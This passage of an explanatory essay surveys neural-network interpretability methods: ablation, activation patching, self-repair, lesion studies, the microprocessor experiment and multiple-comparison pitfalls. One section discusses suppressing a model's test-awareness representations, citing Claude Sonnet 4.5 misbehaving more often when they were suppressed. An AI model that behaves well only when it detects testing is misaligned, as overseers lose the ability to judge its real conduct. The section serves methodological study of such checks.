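Zero ablation replaces an activation with 0. Mean ablation uses the activation's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input picked at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the model's output closest to the original on average.

Suppose a unit has activations of 4, 6, 6 and 12 on four equally common inputs. A later unit computes max(0, 6 − activation), so it normally outputs 2, 0, 0 and 0. The table shows how much each kind of ablation changes the later unit's output.

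| Replacement | Later unit's output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Always 6 | 31 |
| Mean (7) | Always 0 | 1 |
| Resampled | 2 a quarter of the time, otherwise 0 | 1.5 |
| Optimal constant (5.5) | Always 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first unit carries information, because the later unit responds only when the first unit's activation is 4. Replacing that activation with any constant removes the information, and even the best constant leaves an error of 0.75. Any error beyond that comes from the choice of constant. Zero causes the most error because the first unit's activation normally never falls below 4, so zero drives the later unit to three times its usual maximum.

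Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of a misleading replacement "spoofing". They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the three common methods therefore came from spoofing.

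The choice of ablation method also affects which parts seem necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that researchers who use zero ablation have to keep more parts to preserve a model's performance on a task. Zeroing an irrelevant part can disturb relevant ones in later layers. Optimal ablation reduces this problem, but it only measures how well the model could do the task without the information that the part carries, not what the part does with that information.

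Silencing a brain area can have a similar effect, as it did in Otchy's finches. Their brains could adjust to a permanent loss within days, but a model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so its later layers can't adapt to the unusual value.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement from an input the researcher has chosen for comparison. For example, a researcher runs the model on the sentence above, then on a version in which John gives the apple and the answer is "Mary". The researcher then inserts one attention head's output from the second run into the first. If the model now favours "Mary", the head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences and affects the answer.

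The head does produce the inserted activation in normal use, but the rest of the model is still processing the other sentence, so the combination may never occur naturally. Suppose two units are always both 0 or both 1, and a later unit computes max(0, first − second). The later unit normally outputs 0. If someone patches the first unit from 0 to 1 and leaves the second at 0, the later unit outputs 1, and the patch changes the model's behaviour through a route the model doesn't otherwise use.

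*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. In some of the examples it constructs, these activations trigger a hidden pathway, and the result seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. In others, they change the model in ways the experiment doesn't detect.

### Self-repair

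In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a layer of a language model often lowered the score of the model's preferred next token by less than the layer's own output had added to it. The drop should be at least that large, because ablation removes the layer's contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The researchers tested a model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts. For each layer, they measured its direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the token's score. They then replaced that output with the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts and measured the change in the score.

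When DeepMind researchers ablated an attention layer in a language model, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual to the score of the model's preferred token. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers that normally lower that score also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables units, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

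Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in all the model families they tested, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the head's lost contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

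Some of the repair comes from the way a transformer rescales its residual stream. Before computing its final scores, the model divides the stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are larger after the division. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15 and the head supplies 0.5 of it. If ablation reduces the divisor by a factor of 1.02, the remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, and the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough.

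They also found small groups of MLP units that partly cancel what a head adds. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The difference of 0.7 counts as self-repair, although no other part of the model has taken over the head's function.

### Counterweights and backups

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair generally works like this last example, with parts that always oppose a signal but do so less when it weakens. They gave four language models pairs of otherwise identical statements, one true and one false. In each model, one or two "core" units accounted for slightly more than half of the model's ability to tell the statements apart. They then varied the activation of these units using a parameter λ. At λ = 1 a unit has its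 normal activation, at −1 its activation for the other statement, and at 0 the midpoint between the two.

Within this range, the contribution of most later directions to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

where own and γ are constants for each direction. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the direction contributes −2 in normal use, 1 at the halfway point and 4 after a full swap. A researcher who compared only the normal and ablated models might think the direction had switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it. In this account, the direction follows the same rule throughout.

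Of the 81 directions that the core units could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers fitted each line at three values of λ, and the lines predicted the contributions at two intermediate values fairly well. This favours a gradual response over one that switches on at a threshold.

Their measure also shows why zero ablation can exaggerate compensation. Suppose a core unit has an activation of 5 for the true statement and 3 for the false one. An activation of 4 would favour neither. Zero is four times as far from 4 as 3 is, so zeroing the unit while the model processes the true statement sets λ to −4. This pushes the unit far towards "false", although the researcher only meant to remove its signal.

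Ahmad and colleagues tested one true-or-false task, and some other components look more like real backups. GPT-2 small has three "name mover" heads that help it choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changed the score margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them along with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

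This is like the earlier Shapley example in which either A or B was enough. To find the backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much more damage ablating each head did once the three name movers were gone. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard method applied to the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads, but to use the method, a researcher must already know which heads to remove.

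The two accounts partly disagree about GPT-2 small, because Ahmad and colleagues classify seven of the ten heads they could test there as counterweights. Both mechanisms can operate in one model. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) successively removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. As it removed more of them, the net contribution of the backup heads grew, and the heads that suppress copied words suppressed them less.

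Parts of a model also often oppose each other when nothing has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later. GPT-2 repairs itself without showing this pattern, so this kind of correction can't be the only cause of self-repair.

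Self-repair in these models happens within one forward pass, the calculation that produces the next token, and involves no learning. In that respect, it is closer to a mouse's intact hemisphere restoring a movement plan than to a finch recovering its song. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) offers a better match for rehabilitation. It damaged parts of a language model, froze them, and retrained the rest to see whether the model's language could be restored. Hu and colleagues still compare head ablation with the finch experiments, because in both cases the result reflects the response of the rest of the system as well as the disabled part.

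### Removing a unit and removing a feature

A feature can also survive ablation because many units carry it at once. Suppose 100 units each add 0.1 along a direction, and a later unit fires if the total exceeds 5. Ablating one unit reduces the total from 10 to 9.9, so the later unit still fires. Removing everything along that direction reduces the total to zero, and the later unit stops firing. Testing each unit separately would suggest that none of them matters, even though the model depends on what they represent together.

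Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found something similar in a language model with 125 million weights. Some of its units combine two inputs by explicit logical operations, which makes them easier to interpret. One unit distinguished common function tokens, such as "the" and commas, from content words. Ablating it barely changed the model's prediction error (by less than 0.001 nats). But removing the direction for this distinction from the whole layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same length. Removing the corresponding direction for another unit, which tracked sentence boundaries, did 228 times as much damage as removing a random one.

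These figures compare each direction with random directions, so they don't mean that removing the feature did 148 times as much damage as removing the unit. Random directions are also an easy comparison, because activations may vary little along them. A stricter test would compare the feature with directions that have an unrelated meaning but along which activations vary just as much. Even so, removing the feature did more harm on function words, as expected if the model uses this feature to process them.

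Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were often unimportant when ablated one at a time. Redundancy could explain some such results, and so could cancellation. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network in which one active unit raises the output by one route and lowers it by another. For some inputs the two effects cancel, so the unit seems unimportant even though each route affects the output.

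### Changing behaviour through an unused pathway

Patching a direction can produce the opposite mistake, making it seem that the model uses that direction when it doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows how this can happen with two units. Suppose the first is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is always 0, but would make the model choose a plural verb if it were active. The model gets the noun's number from somewhere else.

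A researcher tests the direction that gives both units equal weight, by patching its value from a plural sentence into a singular one.

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Singular sentence | −1 | 0 |
| Plural sentence | 1 | 0 |
| Singular sentence after patching the direction | 0 | 1 |

The two sentences differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along the direction is (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) to the singular sentence's activations activates the second unit, and the model chooses a plural verb. In normal use, the first unit has no effect and the second never changes, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude from this patch that the direction represents number and controls the verb. Patching each unit separately would expose the mistake, because neither patch would change the verb.

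According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Wu and colleagues dispute how common this illusion is in practice. But the example proves that it can happen, so a successful patch is strong evidence only if the researcher also checks that the model normally uses the pathway.

### Lesioning language units

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a localiser, a brain scan that typically compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of meaningless words. In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They disabled the units that responded most to language and, as a control, disabled random units. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that disabling the selected units significantly impaired the models on language tasks.

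*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that the localiser may have picked out "outlier" units, and that ablating these could cause the damage even if they don't form a language network. A random sample would contain few such units, so ablating other units with equally extreme activations would be a fairer comparison. Measuring the effect on tasks that need little language would also help.

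The size of the lesion matters too. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used a localiser to find units involved in grammar, then tested whether models still preferred grammatical sentences after ablation.

| Share of units ablated | Effect of localised units | Effect of random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34% | 0.97% |
| 5% | 15.17% | 12.72% |

The smaller lesion was over five times as harmful as a random one of the same size, but the larger lesion was only about 1.2 times as harmful. Lashley's large lesions in rats were similarly uninformative about location. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a more selective effect from ablating the 5,228 units (1.1% of the total) that it had linked to grammar. The model's next word changed grammatical category 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% after ablating the same number of random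 units in each layer. But a change of category isn't necessarily a grammatical error, since a noun and an adjective can both be correct after "the".

A double dissociation would be stronger evidence of specialisation than a comparison with random units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for one between English and Chinese in 17 language models and found a full one in only five. Ablating the units most important for Chinese harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating those most important for English harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only those five.

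A combined statistical test was nevertheless positive in all 17. It adds how much more the Chinese lesion harmed Chinese than English to how much more the English lesion harmed English than Chinese. If these differences were 3 and −1, the total would be 2, even though the English lesion had harmed Chinese more than English. A positive result therefore shows that the two lesions have different effects, but not that each language has its own units. The results also changed with the method used to identify important units.

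Other researchers have tried to reproduce aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) identified components linked to the symptoms of Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia, disrupted them to increasing degrees, and gave the models parts of a clinical aphasia test. Disrupting these components produced more systematic, aphasia-like errors than random damage of the same size. The choice of components therefore mattered, but they were chosen for their link to those symptoms. Similar errors don't establish that the components work like the damaged brain areas. Plaut's network, for example, could reproduce patients' reading errors without separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

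### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether the place where a model appears to store a fact is the best place to change it. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which researchers add noise to the name of a fact's subject, then restore the original activations in one place at a time. Researchers take the places where restoring activations best recovers the correct answer to be where the model stores or retrieves the fact.

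Causal tracing gave almost no guidance about which MLP layer to edit when replacing one fact with another. The choice of layer alone predicted an edit's success much better than the tracing results did. This makes sense because every layer in a transformer adds to the same residual stream. If layer 6 normally writes that a tower is in Paris, an edit to layer 10 can override it by adding "Rome" and subtracting "Paris". The edit's success shows that changing layer 10 can change the model's answer, but not that layer 10 stored the original fact or that tracing was wrong about layer 6.

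### Suppressing a representation in a safety test

An AI model that recognises a safety test might behave well only because it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an attempt to check for this by suppressing the model's internal representations related to fake or suspicious scenarios. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that these representations affect its behaviour.

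How much this suppression reveals about test awareness depends on the controls. Any large change to a model's activations might disrupt its good behaviour, so one necessary control is to suppress random directions by the same amount. That isn't sufficient, because random directions are an easy comparison, as they were in Oskin's experiment. Suppressing unrelated but equally active features would be a more demanding control.

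Even that wouldn't show what the suppressed representations mean. A representation of suspicious situations might help a model recognise both a staged test and a real attempt at fraud. Suppressing it could increase misbehaviour because the model no longer detects the fraud, whether or not it detects a test. Researchers could check for this by repeating the suppression in realistic situations that the model shows no sign of treating as tests.

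If suppression had changed nothing, that would have been weak evidence that the model behaves the same when it isn't being tested, because other parts of the model might have compensated.

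## What happened when neuroscience methods were tried on a microprocessor?

Researchers don't know exactly how a brain or a large AI model works, so they can't easily check whether lesions, tuning curves or ablations have given them the right explanation. But they can try similar methods on a machine that engineers designed and fully understand.

### Fixing a radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik proposed a thought experiment in which biologists use their usual methods to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. Lazebnik studied how cells die, and it puzzled him that his field seemed to understand less as it collected more facts.

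Biologists would buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find that the radio needed a long extendable metal object, and name it the Most Important Component. Another laboratory would then show that the radio could play without it but needed a graphite object. The two sides would argue until someone discovered a switch that determined which object mattered. An engineer would probably recognise the two objects as aerials for different wavebands.

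The biologists' catalogue would help them replace a burnt-out part, but not fix a fault caused by several badly set adjustable parts, because neither the parts' appearance nor their connections would reveal it. Lazebnik blamed the way biologists describe systems. Engineers draw circuits in a standard notation that includes each part's electrical properties, so they can spot a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen and calculate what it will do. Biologists' diagrams of proteins joined by arrows seldom allow this.

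*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story about a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out the few with faulty displays and finds that all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that a computer needs the card for its display, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

### The chip and its behaviours

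In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience methods on a microprocessor. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that neuroscientists couldn't test their methods of analysis without the right data, and couldn't tell which data would be useful without testing the methods. Using a chip that people already understood was a way to avoid this problem.

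Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's games console. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out the connections between 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. This let Jonas and Kording simulate the chip and record the state of every transistor.

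The chip's three "behaviours" were the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The chip only started each game and ran it without input, because the simulation was too slow for anyone to play and had no joystick.

Jonas and Kording defined in advance what would count as understanding the processor. The processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. Registers are small stores that each hold one byte (eight binary digits). An arithmetic logic unit adds and subtracts the numbers in them, and the results go back to a register or to memory. Each of these modules has its own internal structure. For example, the arithmetic logic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

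The simulation reproduces the chip's activity but doesn't provide this understanding on its own. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a theoretical response to the study, defines reverse engineering as producing a summary of a computation that is both faithful and economical. A record of all 3,510 transistors at every moment is faithful but too detailed to be economical.

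### Sorting transistors by their wiring

Jonas and Kording had earlier developed a method that looks for cell types in a map of connections. They applied it to the part of the chip containing three of its registers. The method grouped transistors with similar connections. One group held information from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. Two others mostly worked as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled when the registers exchanged data with a shared set of wires.

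These groups reflect real differences in what the transistors do. But a neuroscientist might take them for different kinds of cell, even though the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The groups also don't show how the registers, decoder and arithmetic unit work together. The wiring map was far more useful than this analysis of it, because it made the simulation possible.

### Disabling one transistor at a time

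Jonas and Kording lesioned the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on. They counted a lesion as breaking a game if the chip then failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Games stopped | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

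Every transistor on the chip does a simple job that any program can use, and none is specialised for *Donkey Kong* or *Space Invaders*. Yet if disabling one stopped only *Donkey Kong*, a neuroscientist might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". Together with one that stopped only *Space Invaders* when disabled, it would form a double dissociation.

A faulty adder shows how the mistake could arise. If damage to one transistor stops the adder from carrying a 1 out of the lowest binary digit, it still gets 2 + 4 right, because 010 + 100 = 110 involves no carrying. But for 3 + 1, or 011 + 001, it gives 010, which is 2 instead of 4. If only one of the three games needs such a carry to start up, the transistor will seem specific to that game, even though another game that nobody tested might need it too.

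The kind of lesion also matters. A transistor that stays on keeps connecting two parts of the circuit that it should sometimes separate. This removes the transistor's normal function and can also send false signals to the rest of the chip, like the misleading replacement values in Li and Janson's ablations. Forcing the transistors to stay off might have produced different groups. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary might also matter after the first frame.

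### Tuning and correlations

To compare transistors with neurons, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike. They plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently displayed in *Space Invaders*. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some spiked most at one brightness level, and others had more complicated tuning curves.

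Jonas and Kording present five example transistors, none of which directly controls a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the transistors' tuning to brightness came from differences between stages of the game. For example, if the game does a lot of subtraction during a stage with bright pixels, transistors in the subtraction circuit will seem tuned to bright pixels. Showing the same brightness at different stages would help to separate the effect of brightness from the effect of the stage.

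Jonas and Kording next looked at how 64 transistors switched together. Most pairs were only very weakly correlated, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent was badly wrong about how many would switch on at the same time. Neuroscientists had found the same combination in real neurons and often hoped that it would reveal how neurons interact.

A little arithmetic shows why weak correlations between pairs can add up. If n transistors each have variance v, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the number that switch on together has a variance of

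n v [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If 64 transistors have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of only 0.05, the variance of their summed activity is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15 times what it would be if they were independent. Many mechanisms could produce these correlations, including a clock signal that all the transistors share, so we can learn little from them about what the circuit computes.

### Rhythms and causal arrows

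Neuroscientists often record the combined activity of many neighbouring cells. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging the switching of nearby transistors while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*. Different regions had different rhythms, and the rhythms grew weaker at higher frequencies, roughly as they do in brains. In the chip, the rhythms are only a by-product of the computation, although some neuroscientists take this decline as a sign that a brain is poised between order and disorder.

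They then used these regional averages to look for the routes along which information travels, with a method called Granger causality. It compares two predictions of the activity in region Y at time t, one from Y's own past and one that also uses the past of region X:

Yₜ = Σ aᵢ Yₜ₋ᵢ + error

Yₜ = Σ aᵢ Yₜ₋ᵢ + Σ bᵢ Xₜ₋ᵢ + error

X is said to "Granger-cause" Y if adding X's past to Y's own past gives a better prediction of Y. But X may improve the prediction without affecting Y, for example if a third region drives X after one time step and Y after two. Jonas and Kording used a version that takes the other recorded regions into account, but it can't correct for an unrecorded common cause.

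The researchers could check some of the results against the chip's design. The accumulator is a register that holds the results of arithmetic, and the status bits record facts about the latest result, such as whether it was zero.

| Result | True of the chip? |
|---|---|
| The registers affect the accumulator | Yes |
| The decoder affects the status bits | Yes |
| Two parts of the decoder communicate (*Donkey Kong*) | No |
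| The accumulator doesn't affect the registers (*Pitfall*) | No |

Without the design, a researcher would have had no obvious way to tell the true results from the false ones.

### Six components and 25 known signals

The last method, non-negative matrix factorisation, used all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximates the recording as a sum of a few components. Each component has a fixed pattern across the transistors and a strength that changes over time, and neither can be negative. If D is the table of recorded activity, the method looks for two smaller tables W and H such that

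D ≈ WH

One holds the patterns and the other their strengths. The components come from the data, like the directions in a sparse autoencoder, and the researcher has to work out afterwards what they mean.

Jonas and Kording used six components because that number gave the most interpretable results. They compared each with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Two components closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

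These discoveries are correct, and the clock and the read-write signal are important parts of the design. But a component that follows the clock doesn't show what the chip does on each tick. The researchers could name the components only because they had a list of known signals. Comparing six components with 25 signals gives 150 chances of a match, and they presented especially interpretable ones. In a brain, where nobody has a complete list of signals, researchers might mistake a component that follows a clock for something else that happens at the same rate.

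### Were the games a fair test?

The 2017 blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (SelfAwarePatterns) argues that games were the wrong level at which to test the chip, because a processor is a general-purpose machine and a game is software that runs on it. The post suggests testing whether damage affects the chip's general abilities, just as neurologists test a patient's memory or vision rather than their skill at a particular video game.

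Jonas and Kording largely accept this. They write that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. If one program only added numbers and another only copied them, transistors that only the first program needed would probably belong to the adder. They used games because neuroscientists also have difficulty finding a task that engages a single operation. Even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement.

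This is a good reason to doubt conclusions from broad tasks, but the experiment doesn't show that lesions fail when the task is narrow. Jonas and Kording add that locating a function would still be only a first step. Knowing which transistors belong to the adder doesn't explain how they add.

### Did they attack a straw man?

When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop before publication, some people in the audience told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The paper describes its methods as "naïve", although graduate students learn them. It used each method largely by itself, whereas neuroscientists can use one result to choose the next experiment.

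Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment on larval zebrafish. Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly every neuron while the fish swam to hold its position against an illusion of moving water. They then used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons with similar tuning. Some of these lesions had the expected effect, but destroying an area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. The researchers also stimulated small groups of neurons and recorded which others responded.

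Benster argues that stimulation could reveal the chip's modules. An experimenter could set a small circuit's inputs, read its outputs and work out its function. An adder for single binary digits takes two digits and a carry, so it has only eight input combinations, and a table of the outputs for all eight would show that it adds. But the experimenter has to know where the adder begins and ends. Testing half an adder together with part of a register would produce a much less helpful table. Benster acknowledges that nobody knows what the equivalent modules are in a brain, or whether it has any.

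### Is a chip too different from a brain?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". Unlike the chip, brains evolved rather than being designed, and their responses to the same situation vary. They also have backup circuits, and learning changes their connections, so their software can't be separated from their hardware.

Jonas and Kording agree that these differences call for caution but argue that many should make the chip easier to understand. It is smaller than a brain, has no random variation and has only one type of transistor. They ask how methods that fail on a simple processor could be expected to work on a brain.

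That argument isn't conclusive, because a method can depend on a property that brains have and chips lack. Lindsay (2022) offers a better criterion in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. A test system can differ from the brain as long as it doesn't violate the method's assumptions. Averaging nearby elements assumes that neighbours work together, which is partly true of the chip. Matrix factorisation assumes that components add up, which describes logic gates poorly and may describe neurons poorly too.

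The chip's serial design probably explains many of the lesions that stopped every game. The chip carries out one instruction after another, and all programs use the same decoder and registers, so a serious fault in either part affects them all. A brain has many circuits working in parallel, and damage to one region often causes a specific loss, as the SelfAwarePatterns post points out. But redundancy can make lesions harder to interpret by hiding the contribution of a part that normally matters, as it did in the mice with two copies of a movement plan.

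Benster also contrasts the chip, which either crashes or runs, with the brain, where damage often changes behaviour only slightly. Some of this contrast arises because Jonas and Kording recorded only whether the first frame appeared, so a fault that changed the colours or the score would have counted as having no effect. By this measure, nearly half of the chip's transistors could also be removed individually without any effect.

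### How the methods might work

In the slides for *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, a talk about his work with Jonas, Kording suggested ways to improve most of the methods.

| Method | Suggestion |
|---|---|
| Lesions | Test specific instructions instead of games. Switch parts on as well as off, and look for stimulation that has few effects |
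| Tuning curves | Run many programs and relate transistors' activity to instructions |
| Correlations, rhythms and Granger causality | "No idea!" |
| Matrix factorisation | Record many more states of the chip and use nonlinear methods |
| Wiring analysis | Look for a hierarchy of modules |

But a researcher can relate a transistor's activity to instructions only if they already know that the chip has instructions, which is one of the main things to be discovered. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. More data wouldn't give them that idea. Jonas told Science News that the results favour developing testable theories over collecting large data sets without a theory.

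No one appears to have published a re-analysis of the 6502 that uses narrower programs, newer interpretability methods or AI agents. But engineers have worked out what other chips do from their wiring. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) describes how researchers recovered an algorithm from an iPhone's FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured after it leaves the factory.

The researchers began by finding groups of wires and registers that together carry a whole number instead of a single binary digit. They then simulated the circuit, using input and output signals recorded from the real chip as it ran, and followed the numbers through it. Where the circuit selected one of several inputs, the simulation showed which one. When they reached a register, they looked up when it had last received a new value and continued from there.

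The researchers therefore had much the same kinds of data as Jonas and Kording, a wiring map and a record of activity, and they obtained a description of the algorithm. They also knew that digital circuits contain registers and selectors, and what these look like. Their success suggests that Jonas and Kording's main obstacle was not having this knowledge, which fits Lazebnik's view that engineers succeed because they can recognise standard modules. Their success doesn't, however, show that neuroscience methods work on chips.

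### Which failures apply to trained networks?

Jonas and Kording mention artificial neural networks as another system that scientists were trying to reverse-engineer. By 2017, researchers had made some progress with image classifiers, but more complex networks were still opaque. They suggest that if the brain learns in anything like the way these networks are trained, it may be just as hard to understand.

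In the blog post *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, the neuroscientist vigji argues that neuroscience methods reveal much more in trained networks than in the chip. Engineers design a chip in separate layers, so whoever designs the transistors doesn't have to think about the games. Training instead adjusts a network's weights according to their effect on its final output, which ties the network's parts more closely to what it does. This is a plausible explanation for why units respond to recognisable things, but vigji offers it as a guess and doesn't test it.

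The objection about software and hardware is weaker for artificial neural networks. A reader of the SelfAwarePatterns post pointed out that a broken transistor could affect every unit in a neural network simulated on a computer. Ablating one unit is closer to damaging a neuron than to breaking a transistor. A unit can therefore be specialised for faces in a way that no transistor is specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

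Language models are more like the chip in another respect, because one set of weights can do many tasks and the prompt determines which. Suppose an attention head copies words from earlier in the text. Ablating it might harm a model's summaries of recipes but not its answers to arithmetic questions. A researcher who ran only those two tests might call it a recipe head, which would be the same mistake as calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only that game fails without it.

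The problem with tuning curves also applies to AI interpretability. A narrow set of sentences can mislead someone interpreting a unit in BERT, much as the stages of a game misled Jonas and Kording's analysis. The results on rhythms and Granger causality matter less for AI, because researchers can record each unit separately and change its activation to see what happens.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues more broadly that attention maps (which show how strongly a model's attention heads link different tokens), probes and activation patching all repeat the chip study's mistake, because researchers use them without a theory of which structures do what. The concern is reasonable for probes, which can recover information that a model never uses.

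The microprocessor comparison is less fair to activation patching than to methods that only look for correlations, because patching changes the model. But the lesions in the chip were also interventions, and they still suggested the wrong functions. Patching also lets researchers choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as whether Mary or John gives the apple. Comparing those inputs comes much closer to isolating one operation than testing whether a video game starts.

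Researchers can also simplify the network itself. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained to have far fewer connections than usual. For simple behaviours, the researchers found small circuits in these models that they could understand and that were sufficient to produce the behaviour. They say they are still far from fully explaining the complex behaviour of the most powerful models, whose units each connect to thousands of others.

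## How can an explanation of a network be tested when the truth is unknown?

Jonas and Kording could check their results against the microprocessor's design, but a trained network has no such design. Researchers can still test an explanation indirectly. They can run the same analysis on a system that contains nothing to find, or on one they already understand. They can also look for rival explanations that fit the evidence equally well, and make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

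### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, an fMRI study whose only subject was a dead salmon. They showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then looked for voxels whose signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods, and found a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column.

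They had used a significance threshold of p < 0.001, which random noise passes about once in 1,000 tests. A typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels, so noise alone should produce about 130 false positives. Like many researchers at the time, they also ignored very small clusters (here, those under three voxels), which removes some false positives but not a predictable number.

Statistical corrections for multiple comparisons solve this problem. One kind limits the chance of even one false positive in the whole scan, usually to 5%. The simplest version divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0000004 for 130,000 voxels. This is stricter than necessary because neighbouring voxels tend to vary together. Bennett and colleagues therefore used a method that accounts for this correlation. They also tried a correction that limits the expected share of false positives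 among the reported results. With either correction, the salmon had no active voxels, even when they raised the limit from 5% to 25%.

All the major fMRI software packages already included such corrections. Bennett and colleagues checked five journals and found that 347 of the 490 fMRI studies from 2008, or 71%, had used one. The other studies' results weren't necessarily false, but readers couldn't estimate how many were.

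### Networks that have learned nothing

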